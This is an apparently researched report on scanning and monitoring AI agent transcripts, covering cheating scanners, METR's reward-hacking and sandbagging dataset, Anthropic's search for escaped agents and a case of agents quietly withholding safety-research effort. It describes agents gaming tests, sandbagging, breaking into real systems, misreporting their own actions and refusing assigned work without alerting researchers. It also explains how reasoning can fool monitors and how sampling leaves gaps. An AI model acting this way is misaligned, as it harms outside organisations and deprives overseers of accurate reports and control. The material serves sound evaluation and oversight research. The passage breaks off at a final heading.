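On 376 software runs, one of the models had an AUC of 0.74 after a quarter of the run, but a model that used only the size of the run reached 0.79. Failed runs in this set tend to be short, and the length of the first quarter shows how long the whole run will be. If the first quarter has 10 steps, the full run has about 40. A live monitor can't use this, because the first quarter can't be identified until the run has finished.

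On 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, no model reached 0.70, even when given the complete run. The results show how easily a benchmark can reward a shortcut, but they are weak evidence of what a language model could detect by reading the text.

In Traverse's larger collection, human labelers marked the final step correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. A reviewer who opened only the last few steps would usually see nothing wrong.

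CatchBench also tested 11 language models on finding the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs by teams of agents. GPT-5.5 found it in 57 of them (45%). The top eight models ranged from 33% to 45%, a difference of 15 runs, and the data can't establish whether GPT-5.5 was better than the next three. A company choosing between these models would learn more by testing them on its own transcripts.

Newer models did only slightly better. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% over repeated attempts. Random guessing scores 12%, which implies that a typical run has only about eight steps. So even these models missed the decisive mistake about half the time, in runs far shorter than 400 steps.

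### Finding the step in a shortened transcript

CatchBench comes closest to testing judges on condensed transcripts, because Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters. But they did not also test the judges on the full steps, so the effect of the cut is unknown. Jia and colleagues removed repeated messages from the TRAIL logs and did not measure the effect either. None of these studies asked a judge to find the faulty step from a neutral summary or a ledger.

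A ledger with numbered entries could probably help a judge find a wrong payment or a deleted file. It would be less useful for the reasoning and planning errors that start many failures, because it records only actions and their results. In the billing run, it might show that the agent edited the invoice code at step 95, but not that the agent had just misread the manual.

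## Scanning evaluation transcripts for cheating

Judges often fail to identify the exact step at which a run went wrong. Organisations that test AI models can usually start with the easier question of whether a particular kind of event, such as an agent looking up the answer online, happened anywhere in a run. But they have to ask it about thousands of runs, because an evaluation may give many models several attempts at every task.

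Most evaluations report only how often the agent passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that this makes the results less credible. Passes obtained by reward hacking make a model look more capable than it is, and failures caused by a broken test or a refusal make it look less capable.

### How agents cheated in CAISI's tests

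*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) reports what CAISI found when it searched its stored transcripts. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice. An agent can cheat by getting hold of the answer or by satisfying the automatic scoring without doing the task.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs solved this way (at least) |
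|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the software, which already contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks, or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, in CAISI's own version | Crashed a server with a generic attack instead of using the specified security flaw | 4.8% |

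Most of these percentages represent only a few runs. CAISI found that GPT-5 took three Cybench solutions from the internet and o3 took one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 copied from newer code twice, and o4-mini passed five tasks with code that didn't really fix the problem. One of those tasks was to fix a bug that set off an internal check, and o4-mini switched off the check instead.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench data tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none of the guesses were right. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the test files, sometimes to change the expected results, as the agent did at step 287 of the invented billing run. The edits didn't improve their scores, because the scoring system restores the original tests before running them. The company with the billing software couldn't simply restore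 its original tests, because its new library required changes to several of them.

Some of this behaviour broke no rule the agents had been given. CAISI's instructions for Cybench didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs, and those for CVE-Bench didn't require the agent to use the specified flaw. The results are therefore better evidence that some scores were too high than that the models were inclined to break rules.

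CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the scanner. Three models read each transcript, along with its score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list has examples of what should and shouldn't count, and an "other" category for anything new. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

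CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that it helped to start with "overzealous" reviewers, such as a model that flagged every internet search. People could dismiss the false alarms and tighten the instructions, but they might never learn of a kind of cheating that no reviewer flagged. The reviewer models had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether the agent had passed. On the hacking puzzles, they mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts but were much more reliable when given the intended solution. CAISI gives no error rates for the scanner and warns that it may have missed cases.

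### From a question to a working scanner

CAISI contributed these lessons to the paper by Dubois and colleagues, which sets out seven steps for analysing transcripts. The examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. A scanner in Scout can be a question for a language model or a simple search for certain words. The steps are:

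1. State what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read a sample by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs that a scanner can look for.
5. Write the scanner and try it on a few transcripts.
6. Check its answers against human labels.
7. Run it on the rest and follow up the results.

The sample in the third step shouldn't be entirely random. Dubois and colleagues suggest including runs that passed in suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A very short successful run, for example, may mean the agent found a shortcut.

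Their main example began with surprisingly low scores on hacking tasks. When the researchers read some of the failed runs, they saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. So they wrote a scanner that used a model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoided the task without saying so, and a complete refusal.

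In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers made its instructions clearer. Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces these errors and lets a person check each hit quickly.

For the sixth step, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner's F1 score for detecting whether the agent had refused was 0.998, and it chose the correct category from the four 99% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model produced these scores.

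The check also revealed that some agents had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, which didn't clearly fit any category. The researchers added this to indirect refusals and compared the new scanner's results with the same labels. A fresh set of labelled transcripts would have been a fairer test, because the old set had already shaped the definition. Refusals are also relatively easy to spot, since agents often announce them. A scanner for loosened tests would have to decide whether each edit was justified, and the 0.998 result doesn't show how well it would do.

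How evaluators respond to a hit depends on what the scan was looking for. They can run the task again with different instructions if the agent refused, or close the loophole and count the run as a failure if it cheated.

### Transcripts too long to scan in one go

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists "context-window chunking" as a feature, meaning that it divides a long transcript into pieces that fit. Scout also supports compacted transcripts, in which the agent's software has replaced earlier messages with a summary to save space. A scanner that read only the agent's final context would see that summary instead of the early steps.

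Evaluators can also limit what the scanner reads, for example by having it read only tool calls or stop at the first match. Dubois and colleagues chose not to have their refusal scanner stop early, because an agent that refuses at first may do the task later.

Dividing a transcript can separate a suspicious step from the evidence that makes it suspicious. Suppose the billing run is split between steps 286 and 287. The later piece shows the edit to the invoice test, but not the three failures before it. Overlapping pieces would help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, repeats the first five messages in every piece so that its monitor always has the agent's instructions. Each extra piece also adds another chance of a false alarm, as each step does when a monitor flags individual steps.

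### Refusals and tool faults in 6,390 transcripts

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* outlines a study that went further and scanned one message at a time. The study covered nine models from two developers, which AISI did not name. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The researchers wanted to know whether the scores reflected what the models could do, and were not looking for cheating.

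AISI found the most serious problem in a chart of transcript lengths, where about 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the agent's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals in the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score couldn't show whether it was able to do the tasks, because it hadn't tried in at least 30% of its attempts.

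A keyword search confirmed the refusals and showed that 31% of the transcripts from another model, B5, contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. For less obvious problems, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether it contained a particular statement, such as that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. On ten tasks that the agents failed, three of the older models made such statements in 20% to 60% of their messages, having effectively given up while the run continued.

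AISI first tried scanning whole transcripts but found that scanning single messages was more reliable. Scanning single messages works well for detecting a statement that fits in one message, but it would be much less useful for detecting a loosened test, because the scanner has to know what happened before.

Scanning was also fairly expensive, at about £30 per scanner for 90 failed attempts, or 33p per transcript. At that price, running one scanner on all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, although successful attempts would cost less because they tended to be shorter. The researchers checked some positive and negative results by hand but didn't calculate error rates, so the 20% to 60% range is only a rough guide. The finding about B4 is much firmer, because the transcript lengths, tool counts and keyword search all support it.

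### Finding problems nobody has named

AISI's researchers knew what to scan for because they had read some transcripts first. Transluce's Docent helps with this earlier stage. Besides providing summaries, it lets a reviewer search for a behaviour described in ordinary language and groups similar results, so the reviewer doesn't need to start with a precise definition of the problem.

Transluce used it on InterCode, a set of hacking and programming tasks, and found that agents kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A reviewer who already knows about this problem can easily count cases of it by searching for error messages such as "command not found".

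Docent also found a run in which GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly, began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts". Nobody would have written a scanner for that in advance. These examples show an advantage of summaries and open-ended search, but not how much Docent misses or whether someone who read a few failed runs would have noticed the missing packages anyway.

*Hodoscope* draws agents' actions as points on a map, and a reviewer can click on a point to see the action and move forward or backward through the run. Its developers used it to find a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real project and asks an agent to rewrite it. They call the loophole "time-traveling", which suggests that agents could recover the original code from the project's history. If so, a scanner could look for commands that open the history.

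*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied real use instead of tests. Researchers first read sessions to identify and name bad behaviours, then counted those behaviours across 8,600 transcripts of people working with coding agents.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown, et al., 2026) introduces Meerkat, which groups similar transcripts. An agent then investigates the groups that look most likely to contain a kind of violation described in ordinary language. Because the agent can compare transcripts, it may notice problems that a judge reading them separately would miss. Meerkat found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on Cybench as earlier audits.

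### How well METR's monitors did

To measure what a scanner misses, reviewers need transcripts where they already know whether the agent cheated. Neev Parikh and Hjalmar Wijk published a dataset for this purpose in METR's *MALT* (2025), with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. In 103 of the transcripts, an agent reward hacked without being told to. People checked all 103, and also 1,014 harmless runs.

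The dataset also covers sandbagging, a form of sabotage in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Parikh and Wijk found no severe natural examples, so they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

They then asked several models to score the checked transcripts from 0 to 10. GPT-5 was the best monitor overall.

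| Behaviour | Best AUC | Best recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% |

METR estimates that its staff can handle a 5% false-positive rate during an evaluation. If 100 runs in 10,000 involved reward hacking, a monitor with the recall in the table and that false-positive rate would flag 87 of them and 495 harmless runs, for a precision of 15%. That is workable if people check every flag, but the number of flags would be almost six times the number of actual cases.

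Dubois and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that scanners are more promising for explicit signs of reward hacking than for subtle ones. The study doesn't test that directly, because it compares reward hacking with sandbagging and doesn't sort the reward hacks by how obvious they are, but its results fit the idea. The monitor was worse at detecting sandbagging when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, although few of those runs had visible reasoning to hide. The transcript usually includes the code that cheats, but a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. Parikh and Wijk think that some sandbagging can't be detected from a transcript.

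The monitors also missed obvious cases. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster instead altered the scoring program's clock so that a second counted as a millisecond. It left a comment in the code about shrinking the time "seen by the scorer". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without faking timers. A reviewer who relied on this explanation would have wrongly believed that the agent had not tampered with the timing.

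These monitors are now old, and METR spent little effort improving their instructions, so current scanners may do better. The agents have improved too, and Parikh and Wijk warn that the published figures could be too optimistic for agents that try harder to hide.

### Cheating by models from 2026

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it had scanned tried to cheat on hacking tasks. It counted an agent as trying to cheat if the agent went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are far higher than most of CAISI's percentages, but CAISI's table counts only successful cheating, so the difference doesn't show that newer models cheat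 more. AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

The agents' own accounts were poor evidence. When AISI asked the models what they had done, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI's monitor reads the actions as well as the reasoning, and labels both the whole run and individual actions.

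In the most serious case, a setup error had made a task impossible, and the agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The case shows that transcripts aren't the only source of evidence and that broken tests and cheating can occur together.

AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating people had found by hand. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts.

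### Checking the transcripts that weren't flagged

If people check only the flagged transcripts, they can remove false alarms from the count but can't tell how many cases the scanner missed. Suppose a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts and people confirm 150 cases of cheating. The true number is at least 150, but it could be 160, which would make the scanner's recall 94%, or 1,000, which would make it 15%.

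To narrow this down, the reviewers can read a random sample of the other 9,700. If they read 200 and find two more cases, the best estimate is that the scanner missed 97 in total, a recall of about 61%. With only two cases found, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12 missed cases to about 350. If they find none, the scanner could still plausibly have missed up to 145 cases. At that rate, 1.5%, a sample of 200 would contain no cases about one time in twenty.

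The same gap can distort comparisons between models. Suppose model A cheats in 100 runs and the scanner catches 90, while model B cheats more subtly in 150 runs and the scanner catches 75. Judging by confirmed counts, A would wrongly appear to cheat more. AISI's rates could be distorted this way, since it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR's results suggest that this lack of access matters little for reward hacking, but confirming that would require reviewing a sample of unflagged runs from each model.

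Testing a scanner on known cases of cheating helps, but those cases are likely to be the easier ones to detect. METR found its 103 examples through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification. The recall of 87% therefore applies to cheating that at least one of those methods can find, and is little evidence of how well the scanner catches cheating that they all miss. METR also estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless without checking are mislabeled. That would be almost 500 runs, though probably not all of them contain reward hacking.

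Random sampling takes a lot of reading when cheating is rare. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts involves cheating, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 and find no cheating. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours. In a search as large as Anthropic's, which covered 481 million transcripts, reviewers could meet that standard and still miss hundreds of thousands of cases.

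Dubois and colleagues recommend filling part of the sample with transcripts that the scanner nearly flagged or rated as uncertain. When the behaviour is very rare, they suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one for any internet use, and reading the transcripts it flags. Both methods find more missed cases per hour than a purely random sample. But reviewers still need some random transcripts, because a scanner can give its lowest score to a run like the one with the altered clock, and a search for internet use wouldn't find that run either.

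## Anthropic's search for unauthorized access in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts grew out of a much smaller one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began the smaller search to find out whether its own models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

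Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first results. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the second day they had identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. In each incident, the agent's exercise was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The agent was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises had left a connection open.

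When Anthropic published these results, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's usual checks hadn't revealed the incidents either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, but the paper doesn't give the sample size. A 1% sample, for example, can show how common a frequent fault is, but it has only a 1% chance of including an incident confined to one run, and about a 4% chance of including one spread over four runs.

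### The runs that the first search left out

The July search was agentic, meaning that a model decided where to look. Anthropic chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. They scanned this set and found a fourth incident, from January.

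| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it | Simulated |
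| Internal research model | Broke into a system near its target's network address | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of another organisation's machine | Part of the exercise |

The July search missed the January incident because it didn't include the incident's transcripts, so a more accurate reader would have missed it too. A search's recall must count such misses, which testing the reader on known cases wouldn't reveal.

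### Two stages and 9.2 million flags

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

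The first stage greatly reduces the amount of text to review. If the average transcript had 30,000 tokens (an illustrative assumption), a model would need to read about 14 trillion tokens to review all the transcripts, but only about 276 billion to review the flagged ones.

A web address is a very weak sign of a break-in, since it could come from a manual or a code comment. So many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a model checks the flags afterward, but the second stage can't catch any incident that the first stage misses. The four incidents involved seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to a known incident.

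Because real cases are so rare, the second stage has to be extremely selective. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave about 9,200 harmless transcripts for people to check, which would take more than 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts the second stage passed on, or how many of those a person read.

### What the result establishes

Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of recall. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since all came from hacking exercises built by the same firm. Anthropic also already knew about them when it designed the wider search.

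Planting made-up incidents among the transcripts would be a better test. If the search found all 60 of 60 planted incidents, Anthropic could be fairly confident that it finds at least 95% of incidents of that kind. The planted incidents would have to vary in how the agent got out and how it described what it was doing.

The absence of new incidents is more informative. Even if the search caught only half of all incidents, it would miss all of five unknown ones only about 3% of the time, so dozens more incidents of the kind it could detect are unlikely. This calculation assumes that the search misses incidents independently, and it doesn't apply to kinds of incidents that the search always misses.

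Such cases could exist. An agent might run a script whose text the log doesn't show, so the address the script contacts never appears in the transcript. An agent might also do damage inside the company's own network without using a public address.

The search also looked only for unauthorized access. In the invented billing run, the agent downloaded a package at step 64, so the first stage might well flag the transcript. A reviewer looking for break-ins would then correctly find none, and the loosened test at step 287 would go unnoticed. The result doesn't rule out milder incidents either. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several faults in its test environments that models had used, though none of this compromised outside systems.

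One serious incident isn't among the four. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. It also ran the tests itself, so a developer that searches its own records may learn nothing about what its models did in someone else's tests. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 of its own older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

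### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

The July search correctly identified three break-ins, but in September Anthropic retracted its explanation of them. It had written in July that the models mistook the real systems for parts of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

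In the Mythos 5 run, for example, the agent took 1,881 actions and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth. At action 81, it noted that PyPI's protection against bots resembled the real internet. In its next reasoning step, it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It then tried many email providers, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and published three versions of the package.

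Anthropic showed the results of the agent's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the agent's reasoning had clearly treated them as signs of a real system in only three cases, about 1%. The model could evidently recognise the evidence when shown it separately, but interpreted it differently during the task.

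In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before the agent committed to the attack and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the agent acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the agent's belief that it was in a simulation had allowed the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

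The belief had some effect. When Anthropic added a line explicitly saying that the host was on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of restarts it searched for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic concludes that the agent's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its actions were reckless, but found no evidence that the agent was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic doesn't treat as decisive.

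The July explanation also included the encouraging detail that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted that run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript was accurate, but a single run couldn't show how likely the model was to stop.

AISI reached a similar view of its own incident in October. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the run so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. In some cases the model agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried it out. This looks worse than Anthropic's result with the explicit line, but the tasks and the wording were different.

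### Replaying the incidents through monitors

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. One of these, an offline monitor, looks mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions. It uses one model to flag suspicious actions and a second stage to filter the flags. The table shows how much of each run the monitors flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
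|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions in the attack | Caught, no rate given |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | No flags |

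The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most worrying of the three. The agent's reasoning described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the internal research model's run. The monitor caught that incident only because the agent noticed the harm and described it. It flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because the harm isn't clear from them alone. Both effects also appeared on a smaller scale in the CUAHarm test, where reasoning exposed the theft of some image files but disguised an attempt to overheat a processor.

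A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate any run that either version flags. This would have caught both incidents. It would also roughly double the amount of text the monitor reads, and if each version wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, the two together could wrongly flag up to 2% of them.

The customer classifiers' results are less impressive than they look. The classifiers flagged each run within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and they flagged many turns before the agent had reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations, where they would flag the assigned work.

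The offline monitor's 50% without reasoning raises a similar doubt, because Anthropic gives no figure for hacking exercises in which the agent stayed within bounds. If the monitor also flags half of the actions in those exercises, its flags wouldn't help a reviewer find the run that went wrong. Comparing the flag rates before and after an agent left its test environment would help settle this.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like this, though it doesn't publish their detection or false-alarm rates. It built them after the July incidents to detect an agent that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. Determining whether an agent has reached the internet is simpler than determining whether it is doing harm, and depends little on whether the agent believes it is in a simulation.

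When the live monitor flags an action, Anthropic blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode only denies the action and lets the agent continue, and Mythos 5 often responded by trying something similar. Reminding the agent of the rules lost its effect quickly. The agent stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier.

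AISI also warns, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, that faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless and so weaken safeguards that depend on monitoring that reasoning. Anthropic plans to make its offline monitor harder to persuade. In the meantime, it runs an additional classifier instructed to detect incidents like these.

### How a summary can inherit the agent's error

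A summarizer could be misled in the same way as the offline monitor. An invented neutral summary of the Mythos 5 run might read:

The agent registered an account on the exercise's simulated package registry and published a package for the target to install. Scripted scanners installed it first, and the agent used credentials from one of them to continue.

The summary describes the actions correctly, but the words "simulated" and "scripted" come from the agent's reasoning, and both are wrong. A reviewer who reads it would see an agent doing its exercise. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned a simulation at 234 actions and clearly treated the evidence as real at only three, so a summarizer that keeps whatever takes up most of the run would tend to repeat the mistake. A flag on the reasoning just after action 81 would take the reviewer to the passage where the agent recognised that the upload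 might be a real attack.

Careful wording could prevent much of the damage. The summary could state that the agent published a package on PyPI and described the site as simulated. The reviewer could then tell the observation from the agent's opinion, and check the opinion. Anthropic's July explanation shows that people need this separation too, since its staff had the transcripts and still largely accepted the agents' account of their beliefs.

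A ledger written from the tool calls and results alone might do even better. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most results correctly when shown them without the rest of the run, which suggests that a writer working this way would be harder to mislead. Nobody has tested this on the incidents. But such a ledger would omit that the internal research model recognized it had attacked a real company, so the agent's reasoning also belongs in the record, labeled separately.

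The agent may itself depend on a summary. The software around Mythos 5 twice replaced earlier parts of the run with a shorter version. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the agent acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. The figure dropped to about 15% by action 250, then varied between roughly 5% and 25% until the first replacement, at about action 870. It then fell to almost zero and stayed there while the agent published the package. After the second replacement, it rose to about 40%. Two replacements in one transcript are too few to establish whether the shortened versions caused these changes, but a reviewer would have good reason to read what each one left out.

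## Anthropic's research agents and its internal monitoring

In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude agents did things they shouldn't have done. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a case in which agents left part of their work undone, which is harder to find in a transcript. The 186-page report assesses the dangers from Anthropic's own models, covers events up to 15 July, and describes how the company monitors the agents its staff use every day.

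### A decision in a shared notebook

The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to a monitor but make a model trained on it misbehave. The agents shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and instead followed their work through the scores, datasets and summaries.

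One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It acknowledged that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores and other measures still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

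The agent wrote its decision where people could read it, so this isn't quite sabotage. But it didn't alert the researchers, who didn't know they were getting less than they had asked for. Anthropic was concerned that a model had withheld effort on safety research and that other agents had copied it. The problem would have been much harder to find if the agents hadn't written down their reasons.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that this was a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, rather than a sign of bad values in the model. He thinks a model that is going to refuse should do so openly, so it needs to be free to refuse.

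### Why the results looked normal

Suppose the agents produce 40 datasets a day, of which 10 try a new technique and 30 refine an old one. After the decision, all 40 refine an old one. The average score may rise, because refining a proven technique will probably score better than a first attempt at a new one. A summary such as "the agents produced 40 datasets and improved the average score" could be true before and after the decision. A reader would have little reason to look further, like the participants at Microsoft who accepted wrong answers because the process seemed sensible.

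A monitor for dangerous actions would also struggle, because it scores the steps an agent takes, not the work it leaves undone. Refining datasets and submitting them for scoring were part of the assignment. The refusal left two things to flag, the first agent's reasoning and its notebook entry, but a monitor would need instructions to look for refusals as well as harm. The later agents may have left even less evidence, since they could follow the notebook without repeating the argument.

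A better check would compare the work with the assignment. In the invented example, a daily count of datasets that try something new would have dropped from 10 to 0. But somebody has to decide in advance to track this count, and an agent could keep the count high by labelling small changes as new techniques.

Anthropic argues in the Risk Report that this kind of underperformance is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because moderate slowdowns do no critical harm, severe ones would be apparent at the project level, and researchers remain sceptical of model output. The notebook case partly supports this argument, since slow progress did eventually prompt a check.

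How well that works depends on how far the agents' effort drops. Suppose they normally find two useful new techniques a day, at random times. If they stop working completely, they find none in three days, which would happen to agents working at full effort only 0.25% of the time. If they halve their effort, they find about three in three days instead of six. Agents working at full effort would do that badly about 15% of the time, so the researchers might reasonably put it down to bad luck. Mowshowitz similarly expects people to catch deliberate underperformance over time, but is less confident that they would catch poor work caused by a lack of motivation.

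### Which traffic the monitors read

Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use is mostly offline. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account, lists two monitors and their sampling rates. One uses Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning. The other uses Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which normally includes the agent's instructions and earlier steps.

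The last two columns of the table are calculations, not Anthropic's figures. They assume that a monitor catches 90% of the bad events it reads, and that sampling and misses are independent.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Chance of catching a single event | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | 100% | 90% | Almost 100% |
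| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 4.5% | 37% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 22.5% | 92% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.018% | 0.18% |

The monitors check for severe violations of the user's intent, deception, sabotage of the assigned task, damage to security or safety, and attempts to avoid monitoring. They also check for anything that contributes to the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic has identified. One of these is broad underperformance on safety research, so a refusal like the one in the notebook is at least nominally within their scope.

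A note about research plans, however, probably doesn't count as a tool call that might have an impact, so it would fall outside the traffic that is read at a 25% rate. Mowshowitz also objects that the system leaves out steps without tool calls on the theory that they can't be dangerous, when an agent could use them to plan or to persuade somebody.

### How sampling limits recall

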